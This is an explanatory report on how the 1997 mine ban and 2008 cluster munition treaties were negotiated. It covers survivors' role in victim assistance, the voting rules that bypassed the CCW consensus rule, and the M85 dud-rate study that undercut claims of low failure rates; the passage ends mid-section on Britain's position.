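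The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities helps explain what survivors did and won in the cluster munition talks. The UN adopted it in December 2006, two months before the talks opened. Earlier international documents had treated disability as a medical problem and disabled people as objects of charity. The new convention treated them as people with rights and required governments to consult them on laws and policies that affect them.

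Several parts of Article 5 closely follow the disability convention, including the duty to consult victims and the requirement for a responsible government office. The change from "reintegration" to "inclusion" also comes from that convention. "Reintegration" suggests that survivors must adapt to society, whereas "inclusion" makes society responsible for removing the barriers they face. New Zealand's ambassador Don MacKay, who had chaired much of the work on the disability convention, also prepared the draft treaty for the Wellington conference. Rutherford, who took part in all three negotiations, attributes much of the difference between the two weapons treaties to the disability convention.

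Reiterer recalls that the first discussion text, in Lima in May 2007, only required states to "endeavour" to provide some assistance and did not mention human rights. *The origins and influence of victim assistance* says the Lima text did include human rights language. Either way, the provisions grew much stronger over the next twelve months. The Ban Advocates appeared during that period, and some commentators credit them with the improvement.

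The wide definition of a victim was already in a draft before Dusica Vučković made the statement that Brabant says it echoes. She told the Wellington conference on 20 February 2008 that whole families and communities are victims too. A draft dated 21 January had already included them in its definition, and the Vienna text of December 2007 had mentioned them in its preamble. Both built on a broad description of mine victims that the mine treaty's members had accepted in 2004. Her statement may have helped to protect the definition, but it cannot have been the source.

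Much the same is true of Dikic's list of practical steps. Most of it matches what is now in Article 5, and some of it was already in the Nairobi action plan. The final wording came largely from a proposal that 14 states, 12 of them Latin American, put forward in Dublin on 21 May.

Specialists also worked on the provisions for victims. *Recommendations for the Victim Assistance Provisions in a Treaty Banning Cluster Munitions* (2007), published by Humanity and Inclusion (then called Handicap International), reports on a workshop in Paris in October 2007. Practitioners from charities, UN agencies and affected countries asked for a separate article on assistance, a definition of victims that included families and communities, and the word "inclusion". The treaty includes all three.

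But survivors also contributed to that document. The Landmine Survivors Network and a Ugandan survivors' association took part in the workshop, and Rutherford, who led the CMC's work on assistance, commented on the text. Mine survivors had also lobbied in the disability negotiations, where they pressed for a reference to peer support, in which survivors counsel one another. So part of the specialists' and the disability convention's influence came from survivors.

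The evidence is strong that survivors changed what the treaties give victims. Most of their influence on the wording probably came through their organizations, over ten years of drafting and committee work. The speeches that delegates remember best came late, when much of the text had already been proposed.

### Did survivors change any government's mind about the ban?

The evidence on this question is mostly what participants said afterward. The drafts are of little use because they record what governments agreed to, and a government can accept a ban for many reasons.

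Brabant writes that the Ban Advocates' lobbying was critical in changing national policies, and that delegations at the Dublin meetings changed their attitudes from day to day. He co-founded the project, so he is not a neutral judge. Mayne's evaluation quotes a respondent who said that the Ban Advocates "got us away from victims as numbers". Mayne herself concludes more cautiously that direct contact with affected people can make a powerful difference to how officials see an issue, and can contribute to government positions "alongside other factors".

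The best-known testimonial is a letter that John Duncan, the British ambassador, wrote to the Ban Advocates on the last day in Dublin. Britain had strongly opposed a comprehensive ban. Duncan wrote that during the Kosovo war of 1999 he had not known what cluster munitions did after a conflict, and that the Ban Advocates' fortitude had inspired him. The letter seems sincere, but he wrote it after Britain had decided to accept the treaty, and in the passages Brabant quotes he does not say that the survivors brought about that decision.

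Borrie, a researcher who followed the negotiations closely, calls the survivors key in reminding delegates of their humanitarian responsibilities. He gives at least as much space to other pressures, including American lobbying of allies and a technical study of how often one type of submunition failed. Survivors could lose where military interests were at stake. In Wellington, Habib had attacked exceptions and interoperability (joint operations with states outside the treaty), but the final treaty contains a narrow exception and an article permitting such operations.

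The timing in Dublin also supports this. Delegates settled Article 5, the provision on victim assistance, by the end of the first week, while joint operations were almost the last issue they resolved. A government with a stockpile to protect and no victims on its own territory could agree to generous terms in Article 5 without giving up much.

Afghanistan is the clearest case of a survivor changing a government's decision. It signed the treaty on 3 December 2008, the first day of the signing conference, after what Brabant describes as intense lobbying by a Ban Advocate. But lobbying by survivors did not work everywhere. Serbia, home of several of the original Ban Advocates and host of the Belgrade conference, had not signed by March 2010, and neither had Tajikistan or Vietnam. Cambodia, whose survivors had done much for the mine ban, took a leading part in the campaign against cluster munitions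 but did not sign either.

Survivors probably made it harder for diplomats to treat the ban as a technical question, and probably tipped the decision in one or two capitals. We can't tell from recollections like these whether the treaty would have failed without the survivors.

### What survivors gave and what they have received

To testify, survivors had to go back over the worst day of their lives in front of strangers. At the first meeting in Belgrade, people asked why they were the only ones in their family to survive. The organizers evidently saw that testifying could harm them, because a later ten-day course for the Ban Advocates combined practical skills with individual coaching and an introduction to psychological trauma.

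*Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic based on interviews with 14 campaigners, warns that survivors who speak out may relive their trauma or put their security at risk. It advises campaigns to explain these risks to survivors and provide safeguards. The advice is based on experience rather than measurement, and it remains unknown how often testifying has harmed survivors.

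Another complaint is tokenism, the practice of inviting survivors without listening to them. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Victim Assistance* (2017) examined 14 members of the 2008 treaty that had cluster munition victims. Most invited survivors to relevant meetings or involved them in some way, but the report rarely found any sign of whether their views had counted. It found no survivor involvement in four countries in 2016, six years after the treaty took effect.

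Meanwhile, survivors' own organizations were running out of money. Bosnia's national network closed in early 2016 and a long-established local group in Croatia closed the same year, while the networks in Afghanistan and Mozambique cut back their work. Most of the 14 countries offered too little psychological support, and help with employment was the least developed part of assistance.

Funding has fallen further since. Victim assistance received only 5 percent of international mine action funding in 2024, according to the ICBL, and UN News (2025) reports a 23 percent drop in international support for victim assistance. The United States, the largest donor, froze its foreign aid in early 2025. Landmine Monitor (2025) records that mine action programs then shut down in Afghanistan, Colombia, Iraq, Tajikistan, Yemen and Zimbabwe.

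The number of people who need help is still rising. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the most since 2020. At least 4,930 of them survived, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report on the findings. Many will need new artificial limbs and other care for decades, so a funding cut now leaves more people without enough care than the same cut would have a year earlier.

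Survivors' ability to keep speaking for themselves also depends on money. Global humanitarian funding fell by more than 30 percent between 2024 and 2025. The Harvard guide reports that stricter visa rules, especially for the United States, have also made it harder to reach UN meetings in New York. Some campaigns now use recorded video messages instead. Alma Taslidžan of Humanity and Inclusion, which created the Ban Advocates, told the guide's researchers that after the cuts the organization could not "bring survivors to conferences" in the way it wanted.

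## How did willing governments get around the consensus rule?

Survivors could argue over the wording of a treaty only because some governments had found a way to negotiate one. In the CCW, any member could block a decision, and the main producers of mines and cluster munitions were members. Governments that wanted a ban failed to get one there in 1996 and again in 2006, and each time they set up their own conferences under different rules.

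### Axworthy's deadline

More than 40 states already supported a total ban on anti-personnel mines when the CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996. But the protocol it adopted still allowed these mines and defined them vaguely, as devices "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near or touched them. The ICRC feared that armies would claim their mines had some other primary purpose. Maslen and Herby recall widespread dismay, but also a common view that no stricter agreement was possible at the time.

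At the end of the conference, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of pro-ban states. Fifty governments took part fully in the meeting in Ottawa that October, and another 24, including Russia, India and Pakistan, sent observers. According to Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines*, 48 governments agreed on a declaration calling for a legally binding ban as early as possible. The United States supported the goal but, as the Wilson Center notes, would not accept a formal deadline.

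In his closing speech on 5 October, Axworthy invited every government to come back before the end of 1997, within 14 months, and sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. The invitation surprised the governments in the room. The ICRC's president, the UN secretary-general and the ICBL endorsed the plan at once. But only about 50 governments publicly supported a ban then, and Canada risked hosting a nearly empty signing ceremony.

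The Ottawa Process's deadline made delay much less useful. A government could keep its mines for as long as it dragged out the CCW talks, but the other states in the Ottawa Process planned to sign a treaty in December 1997 even if that government wasn't ready. In December 1996, the UN General Assembly helped by urging states to complete a ban "as soon as possible", with 157 votes in favor, none against and 10 abstentions. That wording didn't commit states to Canada's timetable, which probably made it easier to support.

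### Who could vote in Oslo

A small core group steered the process between conferences. Erickson's *Changing History?* puts it at eight small states, which Canada coordinated together with the ICBL and the ICRC. Its members came from several regions and included Colombia and the Philippines. Austria wrote three complete drafts before the final negotiations. The first appeared within weeks of Axworthy's speech, so from then on other governments commented on a text that already banned mines.

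Governments took turns hosting the meetings. Austria drew 111 governments to Vienna in February 1997, Germany drew 121 to Bonn in April, and Belgium drew 156 to Brussels in June. Attending did not commit a government to anything, so skeptics could come and object, and the drafters could adjust the text before anyone had a vote.

Ninety-seven governments signed the Brussels Declaration, which affirmed the goal of a comprehensive ban and sent Austria's third draft to a final conference in Oslo. Only governments that had formally supported the declaration could vote in Oslo, though others could attend as observers. This rule limited the vote to what diplomats call "like-minded states", governments that accept the goal before the talks begin.

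Norway, as host, also proposed letting delegates decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus was impossible. It modeled the rule on the conference that added two protocols to the Geneva Conventions in 1977, so Maslen and Herby call the change a return to the traditional way of making humanitarian law. Delegates adopted the rules by consensus, according to the ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines*. Consensus was much easier to reach because most of the likely objectors had no vote.

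*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reported that the conference lists had 90 full participants and 32 observers. If all 90 voted, an amendment needed 60 votes, so 31 states could defeat it, whereas one state could have done so under the CCW's consensus rule.

A consensus rule protects the status quo because any one government can block a change. In Geneva, a government that wanted to keep the right to use mines could block a ban by objecting. The Oslo negotiations started from Austria's draft ban, and a government that wanted an exception needed 59 others to support it, so it could not hold up the whole treaty until it got its way.

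The voting rule would have helped the treaty's supporters less without the entry condition. If all 122 states at the conference had been able to vote, the treaty would have needed 82 votes, and 41 states could have blocked it. The 32 observers would have needed only nine full participants to join them, and Velin's notes show that at least seven wanted softer terms of some kind, including the United States, Australia, Germany, Spain and Japan. Some observers were close to signing, so such a bloc might never have formed, but the treaty's supporters would have had to bargain to prevent it.

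Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments but never held a vote. Selebi and the colleagues who led the smaller working groups judged where the majority lay and moved on. The possibility of a vote was enough to settle disagreements, because everyone could tell which side had the majority.

### Why the US demands failed

The United States waited until 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, to announce that it would take part in full. It wanted to keep using anti-personnel mines in Korea, keep a system that scattered them together with anti-tank mines, and have the right to withdraw from the treaty if attacked. It was also willing to combine some of these demands with a long delay before the obligations applied.

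The proposed exception for Korea covered activities in support of a UN command, by a state participating in that command, where a UN command had concluded an armistice. It did not name Korea. President Clinton argued that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced a North Korean army of one million, only 27 miles from Seoul, and that mines would slow an attack until reinforcements came. He also said there were no villages or civilians where these mines lay. If he was right about that, the exception would have done little direct harm to civilians.

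Other delegations worried more about what a US exception for Korea would do to the treaty. They also turned down another state's request to use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security", because they thought any such exception would undermine the ban. If the United States had received one, other governments with a dangerous border could have asked for the same. Delegates also told Velin that China and Russia would not sign even if the conference weakened the text considerably to suit the United States, so a concession would have brought in at most one major power.

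The proposal on anti-tank systems also failed. The United States suggested that an anti-personnel mine should count as an anti-handling device if it lay "near" an anti-tank mine. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", and Rutherford describes this kind of relabeling.

The United States did not have the votes either. The African participants, including some of the countries with the worst mine problems in the world, held out for an immediate ban without exceptions. Velin writes that there were enough of them to deny the United States a two-thirds majority. Her list has 26, five short of the 31 needed to block one if every country voted, but Mexico, Ireland and other firm supporters of the ban could easily have made up the difference.

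Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late one night to discuss dropping every demand except the long delay. The ICBL and the strictest governments denounced the idea. Delegates also considered a transition period that any state could use, but the United States did not think this would be enough for it to join early. On 16 September the conference paused for 24 hours at the request of the United States. The United States then withdrew, knowing it would lose a vote, and on 17 September the remaining delegates agreed on the text.

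### Norway repeats the move

The CCW's failure on cluster munitions ten years later was less obvious, because its review conference of November 2006 did adopt a proposal. A group of 25 states had called for an agreement that would prohibit using cluster munitions among civilians and ban unreliable or inaccurate models altogether. Britain meanwhile worked out a weaker proposal with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, and the conference adopted that one. The adopted proposal provided for one more meeting of experts, to "consider further" how existing law applied.

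In *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie (2009) recalls that in March of that year he warned campaigners and diplomats that a mandate only to discuss cluster munitions would be the worst possible result, worse than open failure. Talks could then go on for years, and anyone who proposed a treaty elsewhere would be accused of sabotaging them.

Borrie doesn't think the consensus rule was the root cause, though he says it hardly helped. He blames governments that were reluctant even to recognize the danger to civilians because they feared losing the weapon. The membership numbers support him. The 25 states needed different participants even more than a different voting rule, because they made up less than a quarter of the CCW's members and would have lost under a two-thirds rule too.

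Norway had prepared for this. It had not joined six other states in proposing negotiations in the CCW, because it did not want to commit to that forum. The day before the review conference ended, its foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced a separate conference in Oslo. The American delegation said it was disappointed and that going outside the CCW was "not healthy" for the convention.

Unlike Canada, Norway deliberately included Britain and other doubtful NATO allies among its first participants, because Støre thought British participation would make it harder to call the project anti-NATO. To get them to sign, the Oslo Declaration of February 2007 promised a ban by the end of 2008 on cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", without specifying which ones did. Both governments that hoped to keep their newer models and those that wanted a total ban could accept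 this wording. Of the 49 governments that attended, 46 accepted the declaration, while Japan, Poland and Romania did not join them.

The two processes then ran along similar lines.

| | Ottawa Process | Oslo Process |
|---|---|---|
| Core group | Eight states | Austria, Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Peru |
| Public deadline | End of 1997 | End of 2008 |
| From public challenge or first declaration to agreed text | Just over 11 months | 15 months |
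| Declaration required for a vote | Brussels, June 1997 | Wellington, February 2008 |
| Governments that accepted it | 97 at the conference | 82 at the conference, 111 before the final talks |
| Votes to pass an amendment by two-thirds | 60, if all 90 participants voted | 74, if all 111 voted |

The vague wording of the Oslo Declaration only postponed the argument until the Wellington meeting in February 2008. There, a group of mostly wealthy states known as the "Like-minded", including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Australia and Canada, pressed to add their exceptions to the draft before the final negotiations in Dublin. Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who chaired the meeting, and the rest of the core group refused. They put the proposed changes into a separate document and sent the draft to Dublin unaltered as the "basic proposal".

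A government that wanted a vote in Dublin had to endorse the Wellington Declaration, which meant accepting the status of the draft and the voting rules. Under those rules, delegates were to seek general agreement first but could vote if they failed. Some states in the group feared that they would need a two-thirds majority to change anything. That meant 74 votes, as the table shows, and only 14 states in the group had sponsored proposals in the separate document. Almost all the delegations endorsed the declaration anyway, several of them with complaints about the process, since staying away from Dublin would have meant letting others write the treaty.

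Affected countries had already mattered in 1997, but in the Oslo Process they organized as a group. Many of them did not belong to the CCW. In Wellington, a Lebanese delegate, Ahmad Arafa, brought together the "Friends of the Affected", which included Cambodia, Laos, Sierra Leone and Zambia. A delegation representing about 30 developing and affected countries then met MacKay and asked him not to give way. At a meeting in Livingstone, Zambia, on 1 April, 40 African states called for an immediate ban. In Dublin, 38 of the 111 voting states could have blocked an amendment, so those 40 could have stopped every exception on their own if all of them had attended with a vote.

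The regional conferences helped assemble such majorities. Mexico hosted 22 Latin American and Caribbean states two weeks after Livingstone, and the ICRC held a workshop for about ten Southeast Asian states the week after that. The United Nations Development Programme helped poorer countries take part. Without that help, an equal vote would have been of little use to a government that couldn't afford the trip.

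### What NGOs did and what governments did

Only governments could call a conference, submit a draft and vote. NGOs gave them reasons to do so and made refusing awkward. According to Peace Magazine, the Ottawa meeting of October 1996 was the first at which governments and advocates of a total ban planned strategy together. Steffen Kongstad, the diplomat who led Norway's work on cluster munitions, had learned from the Ottawa Process that he would need strong partner governments and a campaign that could apply pressure when talks stalled.

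The ICRC and the ICBL could do this in different ways. Maslen and Herby point out that the ICBL could publicly criticize particular governments. The ICRC's neutrality ruled that out, but it could lobby defense ministries through its own military officers.

NGOs and governments were not strictly separate. The ICBL attended the Oslo conference of 1997 as an observer, without a vote, but at least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) included an NGO representative in their own delegations. Some NGO members of delegations negotiated the article on international assistance on their governments' behalf. Australia had started the practice in the CCW talks of 1995, so NGOs already had this access in the existing forum, but a single state's objection could still block agreement there.

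By 2008 the CMC was doing some of the work of a well-staffed foreign ministry. Its specialists questioned governments in the informal talks in Wellington, and Borrie judges that these specialists knew the weapon and its effects at least as well as most delegations. The CMC had also written an internal guide to each state's position, and Arafa used a leaked copy to organize the affected countries.

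Some governments thought campaigners went too far in Wellington, where they applauded certain speeches, filmed delegations and picketed the building with placards aimed at particular countries. Canada's chief delegate complained publicly about their lack of respect. British, Danish and German diplomats told the core group that NGOs were running a circus, and after the conference some governments asked Ireland to keep NGOs out of the informal talks in Dublin. None wanted to make that request publicly. Norway paid for some of the campaigning by funding the ICBL's work on cluster munitions, so it was not always clear who was putting pressure on whom.

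### What the treaties gave up

The governments that negotiated outside the CCW got strong treaties without the United States, Russia or China. Russia, which attended the 1997 Oslo conference as an observer, said that the mine treaty "cannot be considered as universal" and that the text ignored the legitimate interests of states that had not fully taken part, according to The Irish Times' *Oslo conference adopts draft treaty on landmines without US approval*. Russia was partly responsible for its limited role, since it could have signed the Brussels Declaration. But signing would have meant accepting the outcome of the negotiation before it began.

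Some supporters of arms control had similar doubts. A senior source told Velin that the loose rules on definition and verification cut off Russia, China and India, and that the treaty "tells others to go away". Australia's government noted that major users and producers would stay out of it. Clinton called for the UN's Conference on Disarmament, where those countries had seats, to hold talks on a worldwide ban.

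The Conference on Disarmament was a weak alternative because it also worked by consensus. The Arms Control Association thought the conference was unlikely to complete another agreement on mines soon, and the first step with the most support there dealt only with trade. CCW members began negotiating on cluster munitions in 2008, largely because the Oslo Process had embarrassed them into it, but they had no agreement by August 2009 and have adopted no protocol since. For both weapons, the realistic alternative to a partial treaty was a much weaker agreement or none at all.

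The ICRC also told governments in Vienna in 1997 that no major treaty in the law of war had every state's support at the outset. In 1899 two major powers voted against banning dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and some states took decades to join the 1925 ban on poison gas. Most states respected both rules anyway. These precedents made it reasonable to start the two newer bans without the states that refused to join, whether or not those states have since respected them.

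A treaty that only some countries join makes sense only for certain weapons. When one country stops laying mines, its own farmers are safer, even if its neighbor keeps laying them. The ICRC made this argument when governments debated how many ratifications should bring the mine treaty into force, saying that even a limited number of members would do significant good. Negotiators could accept light verification for the same reason. A treaty that protects its members only if every rival complies would need broader membership and stricter inspection.

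### Which devices needed victims?

The entry condition, the two-thirds rule, the drafting group and the fixed deadline are procedures that any group of governments with a shared aim could adopt, even if no one has been hurt. Governments can sometimes reach agreement without victims under the consensus rule too, as the CCW's early ban on blinding lasers shows.

Many of the states that held firm against exceptions in 1997 and 2008 had mined fields or unexploded submunitions at home. They had a direct interest in a strict treaty, and a wealthy ally of the United States could not easily dismiss their claim to be heard. Without the injuries these weapons caused, fewer of these governments would have had a reason to attend the negotiations.

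Evidence of harm also made governments more willing to leave the CCW. During its August–September 2006 session, Chris Clark, who ran the UN's clearance work in southern Lebanon, showed delegates in Geneva pictures of the duds there. A New Zealand diplomat told Borrie that there was now a political opportunity to move from wanting action in the CCW to supporting negotiations "in any form". Clark's evidence was about contaminated ground, and no survivor had yet played a prominent part in the CCW talks. New Zealand's decision was also easier because one minister, Phil Goff, happened to be responsible for both defense and disarmament, two portfolios whose interests usually conflicted.

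Governments could give seats to any NGO, so a campaign did not need victims to get into the talks. But the CMC's specialists won arguments in Wellington partly because their organizations had cleared submunitions and studied the results. A campaign without such experience could be admitted and still have much less to tell the delegates.

The end of the Cold War also mattered. Mines were already injuring people in the 1970s, but Sweden and others who sought limits on them failed to win broad support against the superpowers. Erickson argues that in the 1990s the large powers did not try very hard to stop the ban, because it was popular and mines had little strategic value.

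A senior diplomat from one of the states that wanted exceptions told Borrie that the Oslo Process was "a hell of a gamble". He thought the urgency of the problem probably justified it, but that it was an example to avoid in future.

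## How was the military case for the weapons answered?

Voting rules could stop hostile governments from blocking a treaty, but a foreign minister who wanted to sign still had to persuade a defense ministry that owned the weapon and expected to need it. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) describes a January 1994 meeting where national military experts agreed unanimously that mines were a legitimate weapon with no workable alternative, and that their own forces used them responsibly. They blamed the casualties on irregular forces in civil wars. Pity for the injured doesn't answer their argument, because an officer can feel it and still believe that mines will save soldiers' lives.

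### Grafting and the burden of proof

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, is the best-known account of how campaigners answered the military case. Price called part of their answer grafting, which means winning support for a new norm by tying it to one that people already accept. In 1990 few governments thought of mines as forbidden, but governments did accept the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants, and they accepted that some weapons, such as poison gas, are off limits even when they work. Campaigners argued that mines belonged in the same class as poison gas. They used the slogan "weapons of mass destruction in slow motion" to make that argument, and a government could agree with it without adopting any new principle.

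A second old rule, against causing more injury than it takes to put a soldier out of action, could also be applied to mines. The ICRC pointed out that a Canadian mine with 9.4 grams of explosive and a Soviet mine with 240 grams would both disable whoever stepped on them. In the late 1950s Britain designed but never produced a mine that fired a single rifle bullet, which would have made a cleaner wound.

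This second rule helped little against cluster munitions. The United Nations commentary on the 2008 treaty explains that their fragments wound soldiers in much the same way as those of an ordinary shell, so the legal case rested on indiscriminate effects. By then, though, campaigners had a closer precedent in the mine ban, because duds act much like mines.

Grafting doesn't explain why the ban came in 1997, because the principle of distinction was just as available in 1980, when similar governments agreed only to restrict mines. Price also argues that campaigners reversed the burden of proof by asking armies to demonstrate the military value of mines. Until the 1990s, anyone who wanted to prohibit a weapon had to show that its harm outweighed its military value, and armies could simply assert that value.

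Armies had surprisingly little evidence of the military value of anti-personnel mines. The ICRC found no systematic study by any professional military organization of whether the mines had performed in combat as expected. Most governments at the CCW talks had not backed up their claims with facts, because nobody had required them to.

### The ICRC asks whether mines work

The ICRC therefore commissioned its own study. Its main author was Patrick Blagden, the demining expert whose high estimate of the number of mines worldwide Rutherford had criticized. Blagden was a retired British brigadier who had worked in combat engineering and weapons research, so he was better qualified to assess the mines' military value than to estimate their number.

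In the 26 conflicts since 1940 that the study covered, anti-personnel mines never played a major role in deciding the outcome and usually made little or no difference. Armies seldom used them as their own manuals prescribed. They did so only in short wars between disciplined professional forces, on fairly static fronts, where both sides had the time and money to mark their minefields and the will to clear them afterward.

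Few single weapons would decide a war, and an officer may want mines only to protect a position for one night. The study also looked at some smaller purposes. Blagden found few historical examples of anti-personnel mines successfully protecting anti-tank mines, and the anti-personnel mines had little effect on an attacker who cleared a lane with rollers, plows or explosive hoses. Mines were also used to keep infiltrators out, but a South African specialist estimated that a person crossing a traditional minefield, with three mines per meter of front, had about a 10 percent chance of stepping on one.

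South Africa had used a different system on its border. Sensors alerted a soldier in an armored post, who decided whether to fire fragmentation charges mounted on poles six meters high. When apartheid ended, the army switched off the sensors and took the charges down. The specialist claimed that the system had caused no accidental deaths.

The study has obvious weaknesses as evidence. The ICRC had called for a ban two years before it published the study, and Blagden had no access to classified material. American and British army research had found no good substitute for mines, and the study concedes that none of its alternatives does everything a mine can. It also admits that mines had been "all too effective" for controlling civilian populations, although no government could give that as a reason for keeping them.

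Even so, defense ministries could not easily dismiss it, because military officers agreed with it. Eight serving and retired officers from eight countries met in Geneva in February 1996 and unanimously endorsed its conclusions in a personal capacity. By August 1997 the list of supporters included former heads of the French and Canadian armed forces. In April 1996, 15 retired American commanders had published an open letter asking President Clinton to ban the weapon. One of them was Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Ministers who wanted to sign could now cite senior commanders when other generals objected.

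Support of this kind continued after the treaty. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, a 2004 statement named after the study, reports that ten more officers, including some from the United States and Ukraine, thought that using these mines could not be justified in any circumstances. More recently, with some armies asking for the mines back, Tollefsen and Evans argued in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare?*, written for the ICRC, that new technology has made them even less relevant.

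Some governments preferred self-destructing mines to a ban, but Blagden's group expected these to make matters worse. Aircraft and artillery could scatter them in huge numbers, nobody could map where they fell, and farmers would stay off the land whether or not the mines had self-destructed. Ten years later, campaigners faced the same argument about better technology, and this time they could check it against a recent war.

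### The promise of one percent

By 2007 nearly all the governments in the Oslo Process were ready to give up their oldest cluster munitions. The dispute was about newer ones, whose submunitions had a self-destruct mechanism as a backup. Manufacturers and several governments said tests showed failure rates below 1 or 2 percent, and proposed exempting these weapons from the treaty.

This was a serious offer, because it would leave villagers with far fewer duds. The American-designed Multiple Launch Rocket System fires 12 rockets with 644 submunitions each, so one full load scatters 7,728. A failure rate of 16 percent, a figure often quoted for the older submunitions in these rockets, leaves about 1,236 duds, compared with about 77 at 1 percent.

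But 77 duds from one launcher are still dangerous, and in a war there are many launchers. If only 1 percent of the submunitions fired at southern Lebanon in 2006 had failed, about 40,000 duds would still have been left on the ground. An engineer can use a failure rate to compare two products, but a farmer can learn very little from it unless he knows how many submunitions the army fired.

The main example cited by defenders of cluster munitions was the M85, an Israeli submunition that weighs 292 grams. A 155-millimeter artillery shell holds 49 of them and opens several hundred meters above the ground. A ribbon on each submunition unfurls and unscrews a striker, and the spin of the shell drives a slide into the armed position. The slide's movement also lights a delay that burns for 15 seconds. The striker should set off the detonator on landing. If it doesn't, the delay should do so five to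 seven seconds later.

Britain fired 2,098 of these shells in southern Iraq in 2003, scattering 102,802 submunitions. Its commanders assumed that 0.74 percent would fail, which would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four per shell, or about 4,000 to 8,000 in all. His estimate rests on one man's memory, and nobody had kept systematic records.

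### What the M85 did in Lebanon

Israel's use of the M85 in Lebanon allowed a proper check. King, Dullum and Østern published the results in *M85* in December 2007, five months before the final negotiations. Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defense research institute, and Grethe Østern worked on cluster munitions for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that clears them. Norway's foreign ministry, which was leading the treaty process, paid for the work.

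Israel had not disclosed where it fired the shells or how many it used, so the researchers relied on what was left on the ground. They confirmed that the M85 had fallen at 19 of 107 reported strike locations, and studied six of those in detail. At four of the six, a trained team searched the surface and the soil beneath it and counted the duds. The team worked out the number of shells from empty casings and from the burnt-out parts that had fallen off their bases, then multiplied it by 49, the number of submunitions in each shell. Three sites gave firm results.

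| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | 4 at most | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The count was conservative because it left out shells that had opened too low or hit the ground unopened. Three such shells at CBU 601 Alpha had produced 43 more duds, and including them would have raised that site's dud rate to 25 percent. Conditions in Lebanon also favored a low dud rate. The ground was mostly hard, and professional gunners were firing well-kept ammunition under little pressure.

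Eight shells is a small sample, and the sites were not chosen at random. People reported them because they had found duds there, so the researchers would not have heard about a strike that left none. At another site, a clearance group had provisionally estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent, though it expected to find more in a fuller search. King and colleagues say they were not trying to establish an average for the whole war.

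Even allowing for these problems, the 1 percent claim is not credible. If each M85 had a 1 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as the shell at CBU 601 Alpha did. The true average failure rate may well have been below 10 percent, but a weapon that normally met its advertised rate would not have left so many duds at these three sites.

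The design of the fuze explains much of the gap. The backup depends on the same slide and detonator as the main mechanism, so both fail if the slide jams. Submunitions often scrape against one another as they leave the shell, which can crimp the fuze and trap the slide. Tests on hard ground seldom reveal weaknesses in the backup, because the main mechanism usually works there and the backup isn't needed.

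Some sources quoted an even lower figure for the M85, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 percent, which left out duds that had never armed. But other tests showed that rough handling could arm such a dud and then set it off. In April 2007 a buried M85 killed a woman working in her garden in the Lebanese village of Aynata.

Lithuania revived the promise in 2024, when it cited improved safety mechanisms in giving notice of leaving the cluster munition treaty. In response, Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study unchanged. Its *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) maintains that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully alters the study's conclusions. The organization has a strong position on the question, but the notice does point to a problem that better fuzes won't remove, which is the number of submunitions. At a 10 percent failure rate, 500 single-warhead missiles would leave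 50 duds, while 500 of the cluster version, each carrying 950 submunitions, would leave 47,500.

### How the definition put the burden on the weapon's owners

The Oslo Declaration had not specified which cluster munitions caused "unacceptable harm". In the CCW, arguments of this kind had always favored the owners of the weapons, because whoever wanted a restriction had to prove that a particular type was unacceptable, usually without access to the test data.

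The draft treaty of January 2008 reversed this. It defined every weapon that releases explosive submunitions as a cluster munition, then listed exclusions. The first two covered things like smoke, flares and electronic effects, and the third was left blank. A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose wording for the third exclusion and defend it to delegates whose countries were still clearing duds.

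Several governments proposed requiring a self-destruct mechanism or setting a maximum failure rate, but the M85 study had weakened the case for both. The M85 was widely regarded as the best submunition of its kind, so if it failed as often as the study found, others were unlikely to do better. A maximum failure rate would also have been almost impossible to enforce, because the rate varies with the soil, the age of the ammunition and the gun crew, and each government would have judged its own test results.

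The final text of Article 2(2)(c) sets no failure rate. It excludes a weapon only if the weapon meets all five of its conditions, and the M85 meets none of them.

| Condition in Article 2(2)(c) | The M85 in its artillery shell |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | 49 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kilograms | 292 grams |
| Each can detect and engage a single target object | Falls wherever the shell scatters it |
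| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | A burning delay |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | None |

Checking two of these conditions requires only counting and weighing the submunitions, and an engineer can check the other three from the design. The exclusion's stated purpose in the treaty is to avoid both indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from duds. The exclusion also suited some of the negotiators, because Germany, France and Sweden could keep their artillery shells that release two large submunitions, each of which searches for a vehicle.

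### Why Britain changed its mind

Britain had the most awkward position of any government in Dublin. In March 2007 it had withdrawn its older cluster munitions, but it kept the M85 and a helicopter rocket that carried nine smaller submunitions. It had also circulated a draft treaty that would have exempted submunitions with self-destruct mechanisms. An exemption based only on having fewer than ten submunitions would have covered the rocket, so it mattered that a weapon had to meet all five conditions to be exempt.

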